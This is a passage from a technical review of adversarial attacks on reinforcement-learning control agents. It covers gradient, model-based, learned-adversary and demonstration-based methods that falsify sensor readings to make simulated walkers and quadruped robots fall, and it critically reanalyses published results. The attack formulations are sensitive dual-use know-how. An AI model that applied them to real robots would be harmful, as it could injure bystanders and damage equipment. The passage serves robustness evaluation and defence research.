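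Random noise is much less effective here, but how much less depends on how it is drawn. If the attacker draws each $\delta$ independently and uniformly from −0.16 to 0.16, the lean has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.087. It is beyond the limit of 0.2 in only about five steps per million, because crossing the limit takes several draws in a row near the same extreme. If the noise instead always has its full size and only its sign is random, the body fails after 13 steps on average, because three equal signs at the start, or four in a row later, are enough. Both kinds of noise stay within the same budget, but an aimed attack has a much larger advantage over the first than over the second, at least when the controller reads only one number. With many readings, random signs partly cancel, and aiming brings a larger advantage.

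### The same idea with a learned model

Pham and colleagues set out the optimisation in full for teams of agents. They call the attack c-MBA, for model-based attack on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. In their experiments several policies share one MuJoCo body and one team reward. The ant has four policies, one for the two joints of each leg. The walker has two, one per leg, and the half-cheetah has either two or six. The attacker falsifies the readings of a chosen group of agents, $V$, and solves this problem at every time step:

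$$\min_{\delta}\; d(\hat s_{t+1}, s_{\text{fail}}) \quad \text{with} \quad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(s_t, a_t), \quad a_t^i = \pi^i(s_t^i + \delta^i), \quad \|\delta^i\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics model, $d$ is a distance, and $\delta^i$ is zero for every agent outside $V$. The perturbed readings must also stay within fixed bounds. Because this is an observation attack, only the policy receives the perturbed readings, and the model predicts the next state from the true current state.

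The attacker solves the problem with the projected gradient method, starting from a random corner of the permitted box. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three parts:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial d}{\partial \hat s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t} .$$

The factors describe, from right to left, how the reading changes the action, how the action changes the predicted next state, and how that state changes the distance to the target. Computing the right-hand factor requires white-box access to the policy. The middle factor comes from the learned model, so the attacker doesn't need the simulator's equations. If the policy's command is stuck at the motor's limit, the right-hand factor is zero and the search has no gradient to follow.

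To train the model for each body, Pham and colleagues collected a million transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Some came from the trained agents and some from a policy that acts at random. The random data keep the model from fitting only the states that a competent agent visits, which matters for an attack on balance because a good walker rarely visits the states that lead to a fall. The model is an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 1000 units, trained to minimise its squared prediction error.

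Pham and colleagues' clearest example of a physical failure comes from the ant. Altering the readings of only the agent that controls one of its four legs was enough to flip the ant over, and the episode ended after 440 steps. The model-free attacks in the same illustration failed. The example is a single episode, though, and they otherwise report their results as lost team reward, without counting flips or falls.

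The model-based attack did best in those results. On the ant, with a budget of 0.05 per reading in the maximum norm, it reduced the team reward on average by 806% more than uniform noise and 503% more than Gaussian noise. It also reduced reward by 66% more than the third baseline, which was adapted from an attack that another group had designed for the video game StarCraft. The adapted attack trains one agent to sabotage the team, then perturbs the real agent's readings until it takes the saboteur's action.

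These percentages compare reductions, so they can be large even when the damage is small. If uniform noise took 10 points from a return of 1000, an attack with an 806% larger effect would take about 91 and leave the agent with 909. The comparison with the saboteur is more informative because that attack also has a direction. The model-based attack's advantage also depends on how the budget is defined. On the six-agent half-cheetah, Pham and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes to 1.0 instead of limiting each change separately, and the model-based attack reduced reward by at most 37% more than Gaussian noise and 42% more than uniform noise.

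### How good the model has to be

Learned models are never exact, so a useful attack has to tolerate prediction errors. Pham and colleagues tested this on the ant with three models of different quality and found that the attack reduced the team reward about as much with the least accurate model as with the other two. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.33 on held-out data. The second, trained for only one pass through the million samples, had an error of 0.69. The third, trained for one pass through 200,000 samples, had an error of 0.79, which is only a little more than a third below the 1.241 of an untrained network.

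The one-number example suggests why. Suppose the attacker's model is $\hat x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t$, which makes the push half as strong as it really is. For $\delta = -0.16$, the model predicts a first lean of 0.072 instead of the true 0.144. But it correctly predicts that a lower reading produces more rightward lean, so an attacker aiming for a lean of 0.3 still chooses −0.16 at every step, and the body still fails at step 3. The error affects only the forecast, since an attacker who used the model to predict the whole sequence in advance would expect the failure at step 5.

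Errors in direction are worse. If the model had the sign of the push wrong, the attacker would choose $\delta = +0.16$ and tip the body to the left, away from the target. In this symmetrical example, the body would still end up unsafe, at −0.2, but the attack would count as a failure when measured by distance to the target. If only the target side were dangerous, the same mistake would move the body away from danger.

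Average prediction error is therefore a weak guide to how useful a model is to an attacker, because it includes many numbers that have nothing to do with a fall. A model could predict joint velocities well but get the effect of a torque on torso height backwards. The ant result may be explained by a model that has large errors in irrelevant numbers but the right signs for the numbers that matter. Pham and colleagues tested the crude models on only one body, attacking one leg and predicting one step ahead, so the result doesn't show that crude models are good enough for longer predictions, where errors compound. A model that overestimates growth by 5% per step is wrong by a factor of about 2.7 after twenty steps.

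Pham and colleagues argue that training a saboteur is impractical because it takes many samples and full control of the team. In their main comparison, however, the two approaches used similar amounts of data, with a million transitions for the model and a million steps for the saboteur. The crude model supports their argument better than this comparison does, because it needed only a fifth as much data.

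### Who picks the target

The formula takes the target failure state, $s_{\text{fail}}$, as given. Pham and colleagues say that they have no general procedure for specifying it from expert knowledge, and the kind of target they choose depends on the body. For the walker, they set the torso's height to zero. The episode ends before the torso gets that low, but the target still directs the attack downward. For the half-cheetah they set the forward velocity to zero, and for the ant both horizontal velocities.

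Of these targets, only the walker's is a fall. The targets for the half-cheetah and the ant are both standstills. A half-cheetah that stops loses its reward, but most evaluators would call it safe. If the attack that overturned the ant used the standstill target, the flip was a by-product of trying to stop the ant. That would still be a real failure, but it would provide little evidence about whether an attacker can cause a particular failure on purpose.

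On the MuJoCo bodies, the target taken from recorded data worked as well as the expert's target or better. This is less surprising given that the method picks its target for low reward and the experiment scores the attack by lost reward. Comparing falls instead might give a different result. Pham and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with simple moving particles instead of jointed bodies, for which they had no expert target. There, it did only slightly better than random noise when two agents were attacked, but much better when three were.

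Whether the attack causes a failure also depends on where the target lies. Suppose the attacker in the one-number example sets the target at 0.2, the edge of the safe region. After two steps the lean is 0.187. At the third, the attacker can reach the target exactly with a slightly smaller perturbation, about −0.1598. The distance to the target is then zero, so the attacker holds the body there, and the lean never goes beyond 0.2. The attack has met its objective without causing a failure, whereas a target at 0.3, which the attacker can't reach, does cause one.

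A humanoid can fall forwards, backwards or sideways, but a single target describes only one of these falls. An attacker could instead minimise one quantity, such as torso height, and leave the rest of the body free. The walker's target is close to this if the distance to it is measured only in height. An evaluator can also repeat the attack with many targets and count any entry into the unsafe set as a success, even if the agent falls in an unintended direction.

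### When one step ahead is too short

The attack minimises the distance after one step, then starts again from the next state. Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based attack also restarts its search at every control step. This does no harm in the one-number example, because the action that brings the body closest to failure now is also the best preparation for the next step. For a body that swings, that action may not be the best preparation.

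Suppose an attacker can push a frictionless pendulum, initially at rest, just hard enough to hold it 1 cm to one side, and the pendulum is unsafe more than 5 cm from the centre. An attacker who minimises the distance to a target on the right pushes right at every step, so the pendulum swings out to 2 cm, returns to the centre and repeats this for ever. An attacker who reverses the push at each turning point makes the pendulum swing 2 cm to the right, 4 cm to the left and then 6 cm to the right, so it fails on the third swing. A search that looks one step ahead would never choose this attack, because it requires pushing away from the target throughout the second swing. Walking is also rhythmic, so the timing of a push probably matters for a walker too.

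Torso height is also hard to target because it changes so little in one step. Gymnasium's walker acts every 0.008 seconds. In that time, even an extra downward acceleration of 10 m/s² lowers the torso by only about 0.3 mm, while a fall lowers it by tens of centimetres. A learned model must therefore correctly predict the direction of the false reading's tiny effect on next-step height. If the distance also counts joint velocities, which change far more in one step, the attacker may use the whole budget to change them and hardly affect the torso.

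One experiment by Pham and colleagues, meant to find which agents in a team an attacker should choose, hints that the attack is short-sighted. At each step, a greedy method ran the attack on every possible group of a given size and kept the group that brought the predicted state closest to the target. By the attack's own objective, no other group should do better at that step. Over whole episodes, however, the greedy method did worse in most cases than always attacking the best fixed group.

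They also trained a network to choose which agents to attack. On the ant, attacks that used this network reduced the team reward by up to 486% more than those that used the greedy method, 267% more than those that chose at random and 30% more than those with a fixed choice. So the greedy method seems to have done worse than choosing at random on the ant.

Several things could explain this. Attacking a fixed group keeps pressure on one place, where the effect can build up, while switching between legs may let each leg recover. The search keeps the best of many predictions, so it may also favour groups for which the model overestimates the attack's effect. Or the distance to a standstill may be a poor measure of lost reward. The learned method did well using the same one-step distance, so looking only one step ahead can't be the full explanation. But getting closer to the target at each step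 doesn't guarantee more damage by the end of the episode.

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy. The attacker would choose a sequence of $h$ perturbations together and minimise the summed distance over the next $h$ predicted states:

$$\min_{\delta_t, \dots, \delta_{t+h-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{h} d(\hat s_{t+k}, s_{\text{fail}}) .$$

This attacker would apply the first perturbation, observe the real next state and plan again. With a horizon of a full swing, it could discover that pushing left first is worthwhile. It would need more computation per step and would rely more on the model, whose errors compound with every step it predicts. A fall that develops over half a second in Gymnasium's walker takes about 60 steps, and a model that was barely better than an untrained one is hard to trust over that many steps.

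### Imposing a behaviour instead of a state

Another way to avoid the short horizon is to train an adversary over whole episodes, like any other reinforcement-learning agent. The adversary needs a reward that describes what the attacker wants, and most researchers have used the negative of the victim's reward. According to the published abstract of *RAT*, rewards are usually too generic to capture complex safety requirements, so an attack that only lowers them may miss the behaviour that matters. *RAT* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the AAAI conference in 2025.

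*RAT* learns the target behaviour from preferences. A labeller compares two short recordings and marks the one closer to what the attacker wants. A network fitted to many such comparisons supplies a reward. This suits behaviours that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as a limp or a stagger. The manipulation experiments used 9000 labels, which came from a scripted teacher rather than people. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need 25 hours to supply that many.

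These experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and measured the share of attempts in which the arm did what the attacker wanted. *RAT* compares its attack with versions of two earlier attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, that receive the true reward of the target task. This helps separate the quality of an attack from the quality of the reward it has learned.

On a window-closing task, the average success rates of the six attacks compared ranged from 0% to 99%. One attack averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 40 points. Because success rates must fall between 0% and 100%, the largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 45 points, so the attack must have worked nearly every time in some runs and almost never in others. When an attack has to be trained, one successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

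An arm fixed to a table can't lose its balance, so these success rates aren't direct evidence about falls. For the half-cheetah and the walker, the only evidence in *RAT* is pictures of behaviours imposed on a Decision Transformer, a policy that predicts each action from the sequence of events before it. The pictures suggest that an attacker can shape how a simulated body moves, but they don't show how often an attack succeeds.

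Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, object that the preference-based approach requires white-box access to the victim and three separate optimisation procedures. Their attacker instead demonstrates the desired behaviour a few times. They aim to make the victim act like a chosen target policy throughout the episode, whereas an enchanting attack targets only the state in which the victim ends up.

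Let $q(\hat o \mid s)$ be the adversary's rule for choosing a false observation $\hat o$ in state $s$. The victim $\pi$ then behaves, in effect, like a combined policy:

$$(\pi \circ q)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat o} q(\hat o \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat o).$$

The adversary wants this combined policy to be as close as possible to the target policy. Standard imitation learning can't solve the problem directly, because it would have to compute gradients through the victim's network. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of measures of closeness, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning task in which the adversary is the agent. Its action is the false observation. The victim becomes part of the environment, along with the physics:

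$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat o)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The adversary can learn from the result of each false observation, as a walker learns from the result of each torque. It needs no gradients from the victim or the simulator. A large negative reward keeps the adversary within the perturbation budget.

The rest of the adversary's reward comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the demonstrations. In one version, the discriminator's output $D$ is high for behaviour that looks like the victim's and low for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's, and the adversary earns $-\log D$. If $D$ is 0.9 the reward is about 0.1, and if $D$ is 0.1 it is about 2.3, so the adversary earns more when the victim's behaviour is harder to tell from the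 demonstrations. Unlike the one-step search, the adversary maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can accept a poor match now for a better one later.

Yamabe and colleagues consider two levels of access. A black-box attacker sees the victim's observations and actions. A "no-box" attacker sees only the observations, so it must learn from demonstrations that contain states but no actions. They tested the attack in Meta-World, in MuJoCo and in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. They report that even the no-box attack was competitive with earlier attacks that had white-box access. If that holds for falls, keeping a robot's network secret would be weak protection. The attacker must still be able to falsify the victim's observations and run the victim many times while training the attack, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with somebody else's robot.

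Demonstrations are also harder to get for walking bodies than for cars. A person can drive a car slowly past a chosen shop a few times, but nobody can control a walker's six torques by hand. The attacker would probably have to train a second policy to stagger or fall and record that. A recording of a fall has to show the whole transition from a normal stride to the ground, because otherwise the adversary has nothing to imitate while the victim is still walking well.

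The adversary can only induce actions that the victim would take for some observation within the perturbation budget, whatever the demonstration contains. In the linear cart-pole policy described earlier, changing every reading by 0.01 alters the force by at most 0.27 newtons. If the victim is pushing left with 2 newtons, no perturbation of that size can make it push right, even if the demonstrator pushed right in the same state. An attack may fail because the victim is robust or because the demonstration required actions that the adversary couldn't induce, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

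## Experiments that attack reward, and the falls that follow

Most attacks on MuJoCo agents try to minimize the agent's reward rather than cause a particular fall. Whether the agent falls depends largely on how much its task rewards staying upright.

### The state-adversarial decision process

These attacks follow the state-adversarial decision process that Zhang and colleagues set out in 2020. The policy acts on a false state $\hat s$, while the physics continues from the true state $s$. The adversary picks $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, which includes $s$, using a fixed rule that depends only on $s$.

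For a fixed policy $\pi$, the lowest value that an adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

The false state appears only in the policy's choice of action, while the transition probabilities $p$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state. Because $\tilde V$ also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, the worst-case adversary weighs the reward it can remove now against what it can remove later. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an adversary always exists and never needs to act at random.

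$R$ can be a reward other than the task's own. If it were −1 at the moment of a fall and 0 at every other step, the adversary would try to make the agent fall as early as possible. Three of the four attacks described next use the task's own reward, and the fourth only tries to change the agent's action as much as possible.

Finding the best policy is harder than finding the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move on. It earns 1 for leaving state 1, and 1 for every step it stays in state 2 or 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy of leaving state 1 and then staying put is worth 100 from any start. An adversary that can present any state as any other can make this agent stay in state 1 and leave the other two, which reduces the value to 0. An agent that tosses a coin in every state is worth 50 from any start, because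 false readings don't affect its choices. One that always stays is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. No single policy is the most robust from every start.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. The value lost to the worst adversary is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size and $D$ measures how much a false reading can change the policy's distribution over actions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor before $R_{\max} D$ is about 19,800. If rewards are never negative, the agent has at most $100\,R_{\max}$ to lose, so the limit is informative only when $D$ is below about 0.005. Its main use was to motivate a training method that penalises such changes in action.

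Agents without neural networks can have this weakness too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked an agent that crossed a grid with traps by looking up its actions in an exact table. Shifting its observed position by one cell made it repeatedly hit a trap. The attack had almost no effect on a policy that also used earlier observations.

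### Four approximations to the worst adversary

Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a walker because it has infinitely many states. In practice, attackers replace the future value in the brackets with something easier to compute, or learn from experience which false readings do the most damage.

| Attack | What it looks for | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic-based | The action that the agent's own critic values least | The policy's parameters and the critic from training |
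| Maximal action difference | The action furthest from the normal one | The policy's parameters |
| Robust Sarsa | The action that a newly trained critic values least | The policy's parameters and recorded runs with rewards |
| Learned adversary | The lowest total reward over the episode | Many runs of the agent, with states and rewards, but no parameters |

The critic-based attack by Pattanaik and colleagues searches for the false state $\hat s$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$, where the critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the original version, which also used the false state as the critic's first input and so evaluated the action as if the body were really in that state. The corrected attack worked better, but it still depends on the quality of the critic. A critic trained alongside a good agent may have had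 few examples of the bad actions that an attacker wants to compare.

Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, have no critic of this kind and learn only a value $V(s)$ for each state. The attacker can then only show the agent the nearby state with the lowest value. If that state looks close to a fall, the agent may move more cautiously. In the 2021 experiments, a hardened walker earned a reward of 4875 under this attack and 4487 without it.

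Maximal action difference needs no critic. A PPO policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the attack maximises

$$(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat s))^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(s) - \mu(\hat s)).$$

The attack maximizes the change in the policy's action, which may not cause the most harm. Suppose a pendulum policy would push right with 1 newton, and the permitted changes to its sensor readings could make it push with anything from 0.5 newtons left to 3 newtons right. The attack selects 3 newtons right because that is the larger change, even if a push to the left would topple the pole sooner.

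For robust Sarsa, the attacker records the agent's normal behaviour and trains a new critic on it by minimising

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \left(Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right)^2 .$$

The first sum fits the critic to the observed rewards. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, which would send the gradient search in arbitrary directions. The resulting critic describes the policy under test and doesn't depend on whatever critic its developers used.

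Because the new critic learns from undisturbed runs, it values each action as if the attack stopped afterwards. This can matter, as with the one-number body from the previous section. A single false reading of −0.16 makes that body lean by 0.144, and the controller recovers if its next readings are true. If the reward is 1 per step while the body is upright, an exact critic gives every available push the same value, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Yet the body fails if the same false reading is repeated three times. In practice, a critic's estimates are seldom so uniform, and robust Sarsa did topple the simulated pendulum.

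The learned adversary takes its own later attacks into account. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues treated the victim as part of the environment, an approach Yamabe and colleagues later used to impose a chosen behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a second network that outputs the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Training requires no gradients from the victim, but the attacker must run the victim many times and see its true states and rewards. Zhang and colleagues call the attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the worst adversary. For each agent, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the agent's lowest return.

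### The 2021 results

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents on four Gym MuJoCo tasks. The hopper is a one-legged robot. All perturbation budgets use the maximum norm.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based | Action difference | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 2234 | 794 | **636** |
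| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 2786 | 1336 | **1086** |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 3668 | 268 | **−872** |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 1637 | 489 | **−660** |

Snooping is a black-box attack by Inkawhich and colleagues. In this version, the attacker watches the agent for 100 episodes, trains an imitator, uses the imitator to compute the maximal action difference attack, and feeds the perturbed observations to the real agent. On the walker and the half-cheetah, this did about as much damage as the white-box version of the attack, so keeping the network secret gave those agents little protection.

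The learned adversary produced the lowest return on all four tasks, but not for every agent. Zhang and colleagues tested seven training methods on each body, 28 agents in all, and robust Sarsa produced a lower return than the learned adversary for five of those agents. In those five cases, a search through at least a hundred adversaries had not found an attack as strong as robust Sarsa.

The losses for the hopper and the walker are less certain than they appear in the table. For both, the results for random noise, the critic-based attack, maximal action difference and robust Sarsa match those in a June 2020 version of the earlier paper to the last digit. But the undisturbed returns differ from the ones Zhang and colleagues listed in 2020, which were 2554 for the hopper and 3460 for the walker. Depending on which undisturbed returns apply, the strongest attack removed 75% or 80% of the hopper's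 return and 69% or 76% of the walker's.

Each result comes from one agent out of 21. Agents trained with identical settings vary widely, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 for every combination of method and body. They attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic-based attack, maximal action difference and robust Sarsa, ranked them by their lowest return and kept the median agent. They then used the learned adversary on that agent alone. Choosing the median prevents an unusually good or bad training run from representing the method. Testing only one agent also saves a great deal of computation, since attacking all 21 would have required at least 2100 adversaries per combination.

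Half of the other agents ranked below the median, though, so someone who trains only one may well get a weaker agent. The median agent under the four older attacks may also rank differently under the learned adversary.

### What the lost return implies about falls

Some of these numbers imply falls, although none is a direct count of them. A hopper that stood still for a full 1000-step episode would earn about 1000 from its survival bonus. Under the learned adversary, the hopper averaged 636, with a standard deviation of 9 over 50 episodes, so it must have fallen early or moved backwards. The small spread suggests that it failed in nearly the same way each time.

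The walker's average reward of 1086 doesn't show whether it fell, because a walker earns about that much either by standing still for the whole episode or by running at 4 m/s and falling just after step 200. The standard deviation of 516 means some episodes earned well under 1000, and those probably ended in a fall.

The ant, with a return of −872, seems to have failed differently. An ant that falls after a few steps finishes with a return near zero, because the episode ends before it can lose much. To reach −872, it has to keep going for a long time while losing reward. Zhang and colleagues' pictures show the ant and the half-cheetah moving opposite to the direction they were trained to run in. To reach −872 over a full episode, ignoring penalties for effort and contact, the ant would have to run backwards at about 1.9 m/s.

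An adversary that tries to minimize the victim's total reward gains from a fall while the victim is earning positive reward, because the fall ends the episode. Once it can make the victim lose reward at every step, it gains by keeping the episode going. For the ant and the walker, reward per step turns negative when they move backwards faster than about 1 m/s, and penalties lower that threshold. Gymnasium's humanoid has a much larger survival bonus, so it would have to run backwards at about 4 m/s. A fall is therefore almost always the easiest way to reduce the humanoid's reward, but a stronger attack on the ant's reward could cause fewer falls than a weaker one.

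Running backwards may still be unsafe if the evaluator has declared the area behind the robot off limits. A return of −872 doesn't record where the ant went, so it can't show whether the ant entered that area either.

### A direct count of falls

After a reviewer asked about safety specifications, the 2020 team ran one small test that measured the share of 50 episodes in which the agent never fell. The ants were trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns an action-value critic, and the humanoids with PPO.

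| Agent | Fall-free without attack | Fall-free under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 56% (28 of 50) | 0% |
| Ant, hardened | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 2% (1 of 50) | 0% |
| Humanoid, hardened | 68% (34 of 50) | 34% (17 of 50) |

The ordinary ant provides the clearest evidence that an attack on observations can cause falls. It fell in every episode under attack but stayed up in 28 undisturbed episodes. It was still a poor baseline, because it fell in the other 22 undisturbed episodes.

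The ordinary humanoid did much worse, falling in 49 of 50 undisturbed episodes. Under attack, it fell in all 50. If the attack had no effect and the true fall-free rate were 2%, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no fall-free episodes in 50, so this difference doesn't show that the attack works.

The fall-free rate also hides the attack's probable effect. In Zhang and colleagues' main 2020 results, an ordinary PPO humanoid had an average return of 2229 without an attack and 672 under the strongest of five attacks, with $\varepsilon = 0.075$. It earned roughly 5 or more reward per step, so on average it stayed up for at most about 450 steps without an attack and 135 with one. If the humanoid in the fall test was similar, it fell almost every time in both conditions but much sooner under attack, a difference that time to first failure would have shown.

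Under attack, the hardened humanoid stayed up in 34% of episodes and the ordinary one in none. Without an attack, the figures were 68% and 2%, so the hardened agent had mainly learned to walk better. In the main results, too, a hardened humanoid earned a return of 5336 without an attack, more than twice the ordinary agent's. A fair test of resistance to perturbations would compare the hardened agent with an ordinary humanoid that also stays up in about 68% of undisturbed episodes.

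The drop in the hardened humanoid's own fall-free rate is more informative. The rate halved, and a 34-point drop is far too large to attribute to chance with 50 episodes in each condition. The hardened ant never fell, but with only 50 episodes, its true fall rate could still be nearly 6%.

The team also didn't state the budget, which attack they used, how many trained agents they tested or what posture counted as a fall. The missing definition of a fall matters most for the ant, because Gym's rule for ending an episode ignores whether the torso is upside down.

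### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Papers on two of the newer attacks count falls, but for simulated four-legged robots in the RaiSim physics engine rather than MuJoCo. Both attacks come from a separate group, whose lead author is also named Zhang. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests the first, STAR, on simulations of two commercial robots, the Aliengo and the ANYmal. The robots run for up to 4 seconds, or 400 control steps, and a fall is counted if any part other than a foot touches the ground.

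STAR is a white-box attack. It perturbs the observation along the sign of a gradient, as the fast gradient sign method does, but a trained network sets how much each of the 34 observed numbers changes. The group trained that network to minimise the victim's reward, with extra terms that concentrate the perturbations.

| Robot | Attack | Reward per step | Speed (m/s) | Falls per 100 steps | Average steps per fall |
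|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | None | 0.941 | 3.78 | 0.464 | 216 |
| | Random noise | 0.927 | 3.75 | 0.491 | 204 |
| | STAR | 0.622 | 3.27 | 1.420 | 70 |
| ANYmal, ε = 0.1 | None | 1.141 | 3.97 | 0.025 | 4000 |
| | Random noise | 1.128 | 3.96 | 0.029 | about 3400 |
| | STAR | 0.714 | 3.05 | 0.746 | 134 |

The last column converts the published fall rates into running time per fall. The Aliengo, like the ordinary humanoid, was already unsteady when undisturbed, falling once every 2.2 seconds. The ANYmal is a better test because it fell only about once every 40 seconds without an attack. Under attack, it fell once every 1.3 seconds. Random noise of the same size hardly affected either robot.

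STAR reduced the reward by 34% on the Aliengo and 37% on the ANYmal. Zhang and colleagues report 45% for the ANYmal, but that figure comes from dividing its loss by the Aliengo's undisturbed reward. The reward losses were similar, but falls rose threefold on one robot and thirtyfold on the other. The absolute increases were closer, at 0.96 and 0.72 falls per 100 steps. The reward alone therefore gives little indication of how safe either robot was before the attack.

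*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's second attack, AGMR, which also uses gradients. A trained mask marks some observed numbers as critical, and the attack changes those by $\beta\varepsilon$ and the others by $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. The weight $\beta$ rises with the critical numbers' share of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues describe it as approaching 1, but their formula applies a sigmoid function to a fraction between 0 and 1, which confines $\beta$ to between 0.5 and about 0.73. The attack therefore changes every observed number, with more weight on the critical ones.

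With $\varepsilon = 0.125$, AGMR made the ANYmal fall in 4 of 10 episodes on flat ground, 3 of 10 on hills and 3 of 10 among obstacles. The undisturbed robot didn't fall in any of its 30 episodes, so the 10 falls are unlikely to be due to chance. The falls are much weaker evidence for comparing attacks. Two older gradient attacks each caused 4 falls on flat ground, the same as AGMR, even though AGMR was clearly stronger by reward, leaving 0.62 per step compared with about 0.78 for the older attacks. When the group later tested a defended robot, they reported only the loss of reward.

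In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a black-box attack on MuJoCo agents that see camera images. The attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. It trains a "shadow" critic to predict the victim's future reward and a generator to produce images that lower that prediction. A third network helps keep the altered images looking normal, and a learned world model supplies some of the training data. Once trained, the generator needs no further queries to the victim.

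The shadow critic learns while the attack is running, which avoids robust Sarsa's assumption that the attack is about to stop. When Huang and colleagues trained the critic on clean images instead, the attack became considerably weaker on the Walker Walk task, where the victim's return under attack rose from 36 to 118.

Without any attack, the walker earned a reward of 944 on this task. The learned adversary from 2021, the strongest attack on all four tasks in the table above, reduced the reward only to 631 after Huang and colleagues adapted it to images. This adversary has to learn by trial and error how to change about 21,000 pixel values at each step, whereas SEBA's generator can follow the shadow critic's gradient. SEBA also used 160,000 simulator steps, compared with 4 million for the learned adversary.

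Huang and colleagues measured return, image similarity and the number of queries, but not falls. Return comes close to measuring falls in one of their five tasks, Hopper Stand, which rewards the hopper for standing. SEBA reduced the return on this task from 850 to about 1, so the hopper was almost never standing, either because it fell or because it never got up. In a separate "targeted" test, SEBA kept one of the walker's six motor commands within a chosen narrow range 91% of the time. This shows that SEBA can finely control a motor command, but not that it can drive the walker into an unsafe state.

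Fan and colleagues (2026) count unsafe steps directly, but they test their attack on the cars, drones and small wheeled robot described earlier, not on MuJoCo's walking agents.

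## Attacks on agents trained to obey safety limits

An attack that lowers an agent's reward can make the agent safer. Liu and colleagues tried such an attack on a simulated car that had learned to drive fast within a speed limit. The car slowed down, so its return fell from 561 to 497 and its safety cost from 0.16 to zero. An attacker who wants the car to speed needs an objective that treats reward and safety separately.

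### The constrained decision process

A constrained decision process adds the safety cost described earlier to an ordinary decision process, so the agent receives both a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$ at every step. A policy $\pi$ then has two values,

$$V_r^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad V_c^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

and the agent's task is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa,$$

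where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can respect it while breaking the rules badly in a few of them.

A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to decide how much reward one violation is worth. Lagrangian methods, the most common way to train constrained agents, adjust that price during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \kappa).$$

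The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the agent's cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Training therefore penalizes violations less and less when an agent is well inside the limit, which pushes the agent back towards the limit. Liu and colleagues mainly attacked agents trained with a cost limit of 5 using PPO-Lagrangian, the PPO-based version of this method.

### Why the best permitted policy sits on the limit

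The argument starts from tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best policy that obeys the safety limit and so must break the limit. The argument assumes that at least one such policy exists. If the fastest way to drive were also legal, for example, the limit would be irrelevant and ordinary training would be enough.

Suppose the best permitted policy had a cost of 3, below the limit of 5, and a return of 560, while a speeding policy had a cost of 183 and a return of 620. The agent could then speed in a small share $\alpha$ of its episodes:

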